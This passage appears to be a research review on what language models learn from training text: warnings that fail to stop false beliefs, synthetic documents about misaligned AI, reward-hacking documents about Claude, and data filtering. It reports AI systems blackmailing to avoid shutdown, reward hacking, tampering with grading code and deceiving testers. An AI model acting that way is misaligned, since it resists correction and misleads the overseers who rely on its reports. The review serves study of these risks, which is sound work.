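| Correction giving the true version | Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres. In fact Noah Lyles won it. | 39.9% |
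| Denial within the sentence | Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres. | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Repeating the warning around every relevant sentence hardly helped, so the placement of a single notice at the top cannot simply explain the failure. Corrections helped much more, perhaps because they supplied a different answer. They worked least well on the more plausible claims, which are also the ones real readers might believe.

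Denying the claim within the sentence worked best, but the documents in that test differed in more than the position of the word "not". The researchers wrote new documents that discussed the claim as a myth throughout, while the body of the other versions still told a detailed story in which the claim was true. The new documents may therefore have worked better because none of their sentences asserted the claim.

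The 7% rate was for Holloway, the invented dentist. When the researchers asked openly about his job, the model denied that he was a dentist, but it still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill a gap in a sentence about him. Training on thousands of documents saying that he is not a dentist had linked his name with dentistry. When the researchers repeated the training without teaching the model to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

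Other labels also failed. The researchers tried four kinds on the smaller Qwen model, including statements that the story was fictional and that the claim had a 3% chance of being true. Belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% in every case, even with the 3% label.

### Warnings attached to bad behaviour

A web page about AI safety may reproduce a conversation in which a chatbot behaves badly, as an example of what to avoid. Mayne and colleagues imitated such pages by generating conversations in which an assistant misbehaves and starting each document with a warning that a model should not produce responses like these. They fine-tuned models on the transcripts, then asked them three sets of questions. The first resembled the bad conversations, the second came from earlier research on whether bad behaviour trained in one subject spreads to others, and the third dealt with everyday situations in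 which bad advice could hurt someone.

After training on transcripts with warnings, one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, misbehaved about as often as it did after training on the same transcripts without them. The effect was strongest on questions close to the training material, and some of the other models did not show it. In an online discussion, Ivanov put the effects in this experiment at roughly 20–80%, compared with more than 90% for false facts. The evidence that models ignore warnings about behaviour is therefore weaker and less consistent than the evidence on claims. It also comes from transcripts that a model can imitate directly, whereas a news report on a misbehaving AI system mostly describes what the system did.

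A technique called inoculation prompting seems to contradict these results, which suggest that a sentence forbidding bad conduct may have little effect on what a model learns. Anthropic describes the technique as changing the training prompts to explicitly request an undesired behaviour, then using ordinary prompts after training. The model learns less of the behaviour but still learns the useful skills in the same data.

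The findings may seem to conflict because researchers have measured different things. Studies of inoculation mostly test whether bad conduct spreads to other kinds of behaviour, while negation neglect concerns the specific claim or conduct in the training text. If that explains the difference, a warning might stop a model trained on examples of bad medical advice from becoming generally malicious, but not from giving bad medical advice. That would fit the finding that warnings failed most clearly on questions close to the training material. The essay *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* adds that the details of a disclaimer can matter a lot, so a developer should not assume that every warning will fail to the same degree.

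### Reading a warning and training on it

When a document is in the prompt, the model can read both the claim and the warning as it answers. After training on the document, the model has only the resulting changes to its weights. If those changes preserved the claim but not its connection to the warning, a later question about the claim will not lead the model to recall the warning.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deep the resulting beliefs go. They chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility, from an invented political event to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. They compared fine-tuning with stating the false fact in the model's prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 candidates.

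They tested three signs of belief:

- Whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. A model that had learned that bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F had to program a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Whether it defends the fact. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against it for four turns.
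- Whether the fact looks true inside the model. For this they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether it represents a statement as true.

Prompting and training both passed the first test, except on the most absurd facts, but models often abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged. They usually kept the beliefs from training, and some tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the synthetic documents. Longer reasoning did not help much either, as models rarely changed their position partway through an answer, even when the researchers had told them to look for contradictions.

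The probe results were more mixed. A standard probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted facts, could still distinguish most of them from real knowledge and failed only on the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily mean the model disbelieved the falsehoods, since the probe may have been detecting some quirk of synthetic text.

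It is also hard to make a model treat facts in its prompt as it treats facts from pretraining. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to do this by fine-tuning a model on documents about many different facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag at the top. The result came close to training on a single fact in some tests and fell short in others.

Models do not always act on beliefs they learned in training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. Slocum and colleagues found that trained-in beliefs carried over more into practical tasks,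 perhaps because they used far more documents, of many different kinds.

Training on falsehoods can also have wider effects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an informal study of two small Llama models, found that such training made true and false statements on other subjects harder to tell apart inside the model. But training on mathematics problems had a similar effect, so falsehood may not be the only cause. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on claims that contradict what a model has learned can make it misaligned, and the extent depends on how the documents frame those claims. A model may be unable to distinguish a true news story that contradicts its earlier training from a false one.

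Given these findings, the wording of a correction matters mostly when a model is trained on the page. A chatbot that finds a myth-busting page through a web search and reads it in its prompt will probably interpret the warning as the author meant it.

### Why the model keeps the claim

Suppose that a training document consists of a warning, W, followed by a story, S, about Sheeran's victory. Training increases the probability of the story given the warning:

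p(S | W)

The model can achieve this by making Sheeran's victory more probable everywhere, or by making it more probable only in documents that open with such a warning. Both solutions predict the training documents well, because every document has the warning. A user's question about who won the race contains no warning, so a model that learned the first solution answers "Ed Sheeran" and one that learned the second answers "Noah Lyles".

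Mayne and colleagues argue that training has an inductive bias towards the general solution, meaning that it tends to reach that solution even though others fit the data equally well. They tested this in two phases on the smaller Qwen model, using the claim about Vesuvius.

In the first phase, the researchers trained the model on documents full of warnings and on 150 questions about the claim, with answers that did not accept it. The original model had written these answers, so training on them moved the model's behaviour in conversation back towards what it had been before. The model learned to predict the documents while still denying the eruption. Its loss on unseen documents of the same type fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the extra questions, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next token rose from about 14% to about 33%.

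In the second phase, they dropped the questions and continued training on the documents alone. The model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. So the model could represent the claim as false without its predictions getting worse, but it did not keep doing so without the questions. Belief rose most for the most plausible claims.

Some successful ways of preventing belief fit this account. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations that opened with an instruction stating the false facts, calling them false and telling the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model did not believe the facts. Mayne and colleagues report an unpublished experiment in which they put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message. They trained the model to predict the whole document that followed but not that paragraph, and its belief in the claim did not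 rise. In both cases the prompt already contained the claim, so the model may have been able to copy it rather than store it. Slocum and colleagues suggest instead that the training altered some role-playing part of the model without changing its ordinary truthful behaviour.

Neither account explains where the bias comes from, and Mayne and colleagues leave that question open. *Represented but misread* (2026) offers a possible clue. It examined how base models handle negated statements, such as one saying that a city is not in a given country. OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost all of them. A probe trained on statements without negation classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. It seemed to track whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Supervised fine-tuning corrected the models' answers. The researchers did not check whether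 individual answers matched the probe's readings, so they have not shown that the pattern the probe found caused the mistakes.

Models can also combine a negation with the words next to it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How language models process negation*, studied two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models partly suppressed the negated idea, but mainly built a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" pointed towards liquids and solids. This may be why models learn correctly from "did not win" but not from a separate warning. However, Mayne and colleagues tested models that could already hold a conversation, and a base model in the middle of pretraining might be worse at learning from the same sentence.

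### Learning which sources to trust

Some researchers think that models learn during pretraining which kinds of text to rely on. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers with shared features into personas and use these to tell true statements from false ones. If so, a model might discount claims from a conspiracy forum even when nothing labels them as false.

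Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested a simple version of this idea. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and wrote definitions linking each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for a reliable and an unreliable source. The training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases, which agreed with the reliable source's definitions and contradicted the unreliable source's.

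The researchers fine-tuned a model of 2.8 billion parameters on this material, then trained it on new definitions from both sources without any questions and answers. The model used the new definitions from the reliable source more than those from the other source. Nothing in the second round rewarded this difference, so the first round had changed how the model learned from later text.

The difference was small, and the researchers used only artificial datasets. In one test the model learned more from definitions with a new string than from those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. They also replaced the random strings with the words "is" and "isn't" and skipped the first round of training. The model then did better on the "is" statements than the "isn't" statements when asked directly who an alias stood for, but not when asked about details such as the country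 where the person had lived.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to natural writing. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the models' belief in the false facts hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. It mattered much more that the documents stated the false fact clearly and agreed with one another. Mayne and colleagues conclude that if models learn to discount unreliable text, the ability is weaker than one might expect or does not extend to explicit labels.

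An informal follow-up suggests that a denial should name what it denies, but does not show that expert authority helps. Its author first reported that attributing a document to a known fiction writer, or having a credible expert call it false, reduced belief much more than a plain statement that it was false. In reply to a critic, the author conceded that differences in phrasing explained much of the result. Mentioning athletics or medals in the label seemed to help, perhaps because it pointed the model to the part of the story in question.

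In earlier experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that someone had inserted the document to make a model believe something false. Another version of the notice also listed the specific false statements. Both versions weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others.

### How far this reaches ordinary pretraining

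All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on concentrated text about a few subjects. In their main experiments, Mayne and colleagues trained a model on thousands of documents about one claim within a short time. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. A real myth-busting page is one document among billions, and it competes with everything else on the web about the subject.

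Pretrained models also treat Harry Potter as fictional, although the novels present him as real throughout. When readers raised this objection online, Mayne and colleagues replied that many other documents describe him as the hero of books and films. Those documents work like denial within the sentence, because they discuss him as a character. The researchers also recalled an experiment, not in the paper, in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more far-fetched claims ended near 0%.

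One of the researchers reported fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on unlabelled documents about a fictional earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often brought up the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as the plot of *San Andreas*, a 2015 disaster film. Adding warnings never seemed to make such dismissals more common. The researcher now suspects that he trained the model too gently for it to adopt the belief. Still, the example suggests that a model can reject an unlabelled story by matching it to fiction it already knows.

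Readers also asked whether the effect depends on the training method. The learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the weights, differs between fine-tuning and pretraining. Mayne and colleagues agreed that it was worth testing lower rates and spreading the documents out over pretraining. Like Penman, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Changing the number of additional weights made little difference, but they did not try training the whole model.

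The researchers suspect that models have not read enough labelled documents to learn what the labels mean. If so, a developer could teach the convention by training on both labelled documents and documents that coherently describe the same claims as false, for many different claims. The researchers tried this on a small scale, with mixed or negative results.

Retracted scientific papers are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because journals usually leave them online with a notice added at the top. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that had been retracted before October 2023. The models identified between 12% and 18% of them as retracted. They wrongly labelled as retracted only about 0.1% of the ordinary papers for which they gave a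 usable answer, so they had learned something about the retractions. Often a model replied that the title and abstract showed no sign of a retraction, as if it were relying only on the text it had been given.

Thelwall tested only whether models could identify the retractions. In rough early experiments, Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models treated the retracted findings as true. In some cases, a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about its subject but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. Negation neglect would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. The training data may have contained copies of the paper from before the retraction and years of news stories reporting the original result.

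Researchers could run a cleaner test on a model with public training data, because they could find every copy it was trained on. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of such a model, OLMo 3 7B, confidently repeating an invalidated scientific claim. Nobody has yet traced such an error to documents that carried a warning.

Pretraining offers models some protection, but it probably comes from the rest of the web rather than from the warnings. As *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes, developers usually mix pretraining documents together without recording where each came from, so a model has to judge sources largely by their style. A famous myth has thousands of coherent rebuttals, but an obscure rumour may have only one, from a local newspaper that prints the rumour in full under the word "false". If several websites copy that article, the model may be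 trained on the rumour many times and on very few sentences that contradict it. No experiment has tested this case directly.

### Wording a correction

The safest working assumption for a developer is that a model may learn each sentence of a page as if it stood alone. The poison-safety leaflet dismisses a home remedy. If the remedy were burnt toast, the author could word the warning in either of these ways:

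- MYTH: Burnt toast soaks up poison in the stomach. This is false.
- Burnt toast does not soak up poison in the stomach.

A parent learns the same thing from both versions. In the version with the label, however, the second sentence states the myth in full, and training makes that sentence more probable. The other version never asserts the myth. It still links toast with poison, as we would expect from the dentist experiment, so the leaflet should also tell parents what to do instead, which is to ring the emergency number at once.

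News corrections often have the structure that worked worst in the experiments: a notice at the top of an article that still contains the mistaken sentence. For training, it would be better to change the sentence itself and state the correct fact beside it. Correcting a number may not be enough. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts that inflated the number of people arrested for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped giving the inflated number but still output the claim that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording about the arrests led to the same claim even when the posts gave a count of 24 throughout.

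Gligorić and her colleagues found that classifiers were better at recognising counterspeech when the writer used words such as "fake" or "misleading". A page that repeats a myth in full and surrounds it with such words may therefore pass a filter easily and still teach the model the myth. A developer could add a third question to the labelling rule, about whether the page states the false claim in a sentence of its own, and have the pages that do rewritten. It would be sensible to start with medical claims that few other pages discuss.

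None of this rewording removes operational detail, such as the names of the leaflet's two household products.

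## What models learn from reports and warnings about misbehaving AI

Unlike the other three documents, the magazine article about the AI system that deceived its testers describes the kind of system the model will later become. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on many accounts of AIs that deceive people or seek power could learn to predict that an AI assistant will act that way, and then do so itself when a developer gives it that role.

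The worry arises because base models learn from their training text how to continue a page. If a page begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes a difficult choice, a base model predicts what such an assistant would do next. The AIs in its training text, many of them from science fiction, shape that prediction. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mixture of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character.

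In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, set out the hypothesis and urged developers to test it. The idea is older than his essay, and Tice and colleagues also credit Janus (2022) and Joe Carlsmith (2024). In *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner told the news site Transformer that the idea was "pretty hypothetical". A commenter on his essay suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents about AI. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that scattering such text through ordinary pretraining data would be a more interesting test.

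### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran a test of that kind. They pretrained four models on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly ordinary web text, and varied only the material about AI. They left the web text unfiltered for the first model and used a blocklist to remove nearly everything about AI for the second. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the unfiltered text, amounting to about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly for the third model and behaving well for the fourth.

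Some terms on the blocklist, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough to remove a document on their own. Others led to removal only when a word for an intelligent machine appeared in the same document as a negative word such as "dangerous" or "deceives". The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 documents about misbehaving AI in a hand-labelled test set while flagging less than 10% of the training data. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they replaced the flagged documents with repeats of documents that had passed.

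They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor adopt the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply. The researchers had Claude write 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, they generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind. The documents included news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents.

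The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, close to the unfiltered model's 45%. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to pick an answer because of its position in the list. The researchers asked each question in both orders to correct for this, but the score may still reflect confusion as well as an expectation that AI will misbehave. The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the misalignment documents, especially as the held-out score didn't change.

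Stronger evidence comes from two more models, which were trained on the misalignment documents late. One saw them only in the last 9% of base training and chose the misaligned action on 67% of the matched questions. The other saw them in a final extra stage of one billion tokens and chose the misaligned action on 74%. Guessing cannot explain these scores, and scores on the held-out questions also rose, to 60% and 68%.

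The documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect in the main experiment, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions, but the documents' close resemblance to the test may explain much of it. The researchers also rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, for example by adding a loyal AI companion to *Huckleberry Finn*, and these helped far less. They suggest this is because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because a small model cannot generalize from a friendly companion on a raft to a decision about its own successor.

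None of these comparisons isolates the effect of journalism. The blocklist removed reporting, research and fiction together, along with documents that had little to do with AI. One removed document was a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics at a university. Another was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking before a guest remarked that humans would always be in conflict with an equally intelligent species. The synthetic documents also mixed news stories with film plots.

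A cleaner experiment would remove only the news from one corpus and only the fiction from another. Tice and colleagues say training one of their models cost about $35,000, so a university could afford the experiment.

### What post-training leaves behind

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the matched questions, the unfiltered model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, and the model with alignment documents 9%.

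The model with misalignment documents scored 21%, better than the unfiltered and filtered models. It had the worst score before post-training, so this result doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. The models that got the misalignment documents late, however, stayed worse than the baseline, at 42% and 43%. If early exposure helps and late exposure harms, developers would have to consider when a model is trained on an article as well as what the article describes. But the researchers have no tested explanation for the difference.

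These results have also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier draft, Tice and colleagues reported that the model trained with misalignment documents remained worse than the baseline after post-training, at 60% against 46% without the instruction to be harmless. That draft added the documents only late in training, which may be why its result was the opposite of the later version's. It also reported that further training on harmless tasks made the models revert to their earlier misalignment. That effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with much more data, and they conceded that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". They trained only one model per condition, so the error margins cover differences in the wording of the questions but not chance variation between training runs.

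The two-option format is another limit, because a model that picks the honest option might still deceive someone during a long task. These models were too small for the researchers to test that. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

### Documents about one named model

Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems in various invented situations. In January 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, had described an experiment at Anthropic that used generated documents about Claude, the model that the company was training. The documents discussed reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training while violating the intent of the request, but gave no examples for the model to copy. One set stated that Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and the other stated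 that it never does.

They trained several base models on one of the two sets of documents, then gave them office-style tasks that tempted them to cut corners. The largest model in one series cut corners on 4.7% of tasks before the training, 9.1% after the documents that described Claude as a cheat, and 3.5% after the other set. The rates for a version of Claude Haiku were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. But one model did not get worse after the first set, and the smallest did not improve after the second.

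As a side effect, the reassuring documents made the largest model reason more often about how to earn reward. It did so in 2.2% of its answers, up from 0.5%, because some of the documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. A text that denies a behaviour can therefore still make the model consider the motive behind it, much as the denials about the invented dentist linked his name with dentistry.

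Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deceiving the user or tampering with the code that graded the model's work. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained, some of them within the margin of error. In a further experiment, after post-training had suppressed the tendency, the researchers trained the models on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those that had seen the documents depicting Claude as a cheat reasoned about reward much more often. The documents may therefore have had a lasting effect that ordinary tests did not detect.

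Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They trained on 92 to 150 million tokens of text at the end of pretraining, and unlike newspaper articles, the documents all repeated a few flat statements about one model.

Real articles do sometimes name a model, though. The AI Futures Project essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* mentions one expert's view that such articles may carry more risk than stories about AI in general, because a later model could identify with the one described. Nobody has directly compared the effects of the two kinds of text. If the expert is right, the magazine article would matter more for the developer whose system it describes than for that developer's competitors.

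### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

The hypothesis reached the general press in May 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude Opus 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now attributed this behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner (2026) reported the explanation for Euronews in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. The website Futurism was scornful and accused the company of blaming humanity's journalism, fiction and social media posts for the conduct of its own product.

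*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful account than the headlines. It considers whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover the situation, and mostly favours the second explanation. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and a goal of its own. The paper argues that, without relevant training, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, based on expectations it "most likely" learned from science fiction.

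The researchers offer three pieces of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a similar test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the name. Misbehaviour fell during later reinforcement learning, so the rewards probably did not cause it. Misbehaviour also fell when the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail.

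All three fit the explanation, but none tests it directly, because Kutasov and colleagues did not remove the science fiction and retrain the model. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour regardless of what had made it bad. The filtered models of Tice and colleagues are closer to a direct test, but they are far smaller than Claude and were not tested in a blackmail scenario. The evidence also concerns fiction more than news. News reports of a model attempting blackmail add to the same body of text, but no one has measured how much they contribute.

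Kutasov and colleagues provide better evidence about the remedy. When they trained a model on a larger set of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles difficult conversations calmly cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

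Their experiments with conversations suggest good examples should include reasons. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient data showed the assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of the transcripts with explanations, and the model also did better on a broader test of its conduct.

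This may be why stories helped Claude more than the rewritten novels helped Tice and colleagues' models. Anthropic's stories narrate how the AI reaches its decisions, and its models were also more capable. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which feature of the stories matters, and that any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

### Attempts to repeat the result

AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that such effects would matter little in practice, because post-training influences a model's conduct much more than pretraining does. The group pointed out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator, and cited Hu and colleagues' finding that post-training removed the worst effects. One reader objected that a model might fall back on characters from pretraining in situations far enough from anything in post-training. Kutasov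 and colleagues later reached nearly the same conclusion about the blackmail.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger test, using a model the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, another on the same number of tokens of the misalignment documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

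On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. That order did not hold in conversations, where the models trained on either set of documents behaved as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. On most tests, which set the model had seen made no consistent difference. The model with alignment documents did better on a blackmail scenario, but the one with misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models had similar average scores on tasks where they acted as agents.

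OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may help by drawing the model's attention to the subject, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. A model that has seen many descriptions of deception might learn more quickly from later training which behaviour to avoid. The researchers also suggest that the documents may have made the models better at noticing tests without improving their behaviour elsewhere.

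Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships, and trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one. When the fair choice was no longer the most profitable, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% if 164 of the examples (2%) showed an AI putting profit first.

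The model still knew the charter after this and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A developer who checked the effect of some uplifting documents by asking the model about its values would not have noticed a problem.

Baines and colleagues also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but never in the later examples. The documents raised obedience to these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents only described the rules in general terms, without showing an AI applying them. News reports also usually describe an AI's behaviour from the outside, so they may influence models less than fiction that follows an AI through its decisions, but this experiment didn't compare the two.

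The studies conflict less than they seem to. The effect of Anthropic's documents lasted through later training that pushed in the same direction. In OpenAI's study, the later training was about other subjects, and the effect mostly faded outside the original questions. In the ship experiment, a few examples that pointed the other way overturned the effect. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can determine which values a model learns from ambiguous examples in later training. What a model learns from text about AI is probably best thought of as a default that applies where later training is ambiguous or doesn't cover the subject. Baines and colleagues caution that the published methods they tested may be worse than those leading developers use.

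### Removing, keeping or outweighing the accounts

The case for removing such text is that the filtered model chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered one, both before and after post-training. A model's defaults matter most in situations that nobody foresaw, because developers cannot write safety training for them. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still need to filter out detailed discussions of how people monitor models, since these could help a model evade tests.

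Some people want writers to limit what they publish. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post written the week after Hu and colleagues published, advises against public discussion of AI threats that are highly novel or particularly catastrophic, but supports openness about the rest. Others doubt that withholding posts would help. One commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that a few missing posts would make no difference among trillions of tokens. AI Futures Project agrees, and adds that if the problem turns out to be real, developers can clean their own data far more easily than they can persuade the world to stop talking about AI. This seems right. A public warning does some good when it reaches legislators and engineers, and developers can exclude it from training without anyone having to withdraw it.

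The main reason to keep the text is that a model needs to understand these failures to help people study them. An engineer who asks a model to look for signs of deception in another system's logs needs one that knows what deception by an AI looks like. None of the studies measured how much worse a filtered model would be at such work. Tice and colleagues' filtered model gave answers closer to chance on personality tests, which hints that a filtered model loses some useful understanding. They attributed the result to a poor grasp of how an AI should behave.

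Good conduct seems to require some of the same knowledge. In many of the alignment documents that worked well, the AI considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it. After training on the advice conversations, Claude reasoned similarly in the blackmail test, identifying blackmail as an option and then explaining why it would be wrong. Removing every mention of AI blackmail from a corpus would also remove any account of an AI deciding against it.

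Adding good examples avoids most of this conflict and has worked better than deletion in the experiments so far. Once Tice and colleagues had added alignment documents, filtering the rest of the corpus brought only a small further improvement, from 9% to 7% after post-training. Adding the documents only in the last billion tokens of base training gave the same 9% as adding them throughout. The added documents also lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points, a drop the researchers think better documents could reduce.

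Good examples do not make a model robust, however. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on alignment documents. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, warn that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment from standard tests while it still appears in particular contexts. Reinforcement learning is another way to supply good examples. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that rewarding good behaviour in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the subjects they trained on, and that the improvement held up under adversarial pressure.

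For the magazine article, this evidence favours keeping the account of the deception and possibly cutting the passages on how the testers caught it. The developer could then add documents in which an AI faces the same forbidden shortcut, refuses to take it and explains why. Post-training should include tasks that offer similar shortcuts, because a few examples that reward the shortcut may undo what the model learned from the documents. The developer should also test the finished model on such a task, since its behaviour could change even if its opinions about honesty stayed the same.

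## What deleting the documents removes and what it costs

Deletion is the simplest of the six options, and it has worked fairly well for technical knowledge. Two teams removed text about dangerous science and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models did worse on that subject but about as well on general tests as models trained on all the text. Neither team tested the models on first aid, poison control or other practical knowledge that people pick up from warnings and lessons, so the drawbacks of deletion are much less certain than the benefits.

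### Removing biology from a training corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers wanted to stop a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the topics in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that covers subjects such as virus research methods. The test comes with 24,453 research papers on the same topics, which gave the researchers examples of what to remove.

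Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist. A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and the researchers dropped terms that were just as common in general biology. This left 6,178 terms. If a document contains two or more of them, it goes to the second stage, a small classifier that estimates how likely the document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Nearly all the classifier's labelled examples were research papers, so the researchers had a model rewrite many of them as articles, lectures and exams.

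The main part of training used 500 billion tokens of web text, which the researchers filtered with the blocklist alone in their principal experiments. This removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. Training ended with another 50 billion tokens that contained more science and more worked examples. For these tokens, the researchers tried the blocklist alone, which removed 9.36% of the documents, and both stages together, which removed 4.96%. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

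The researchers tested the model for the unwanted knowledge in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model was given each question with four answers. The researchers left out questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answers alone. In the other test, the model was given only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

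| Filtering of main text / final text | Multiple choice | Most probable answer | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist / both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

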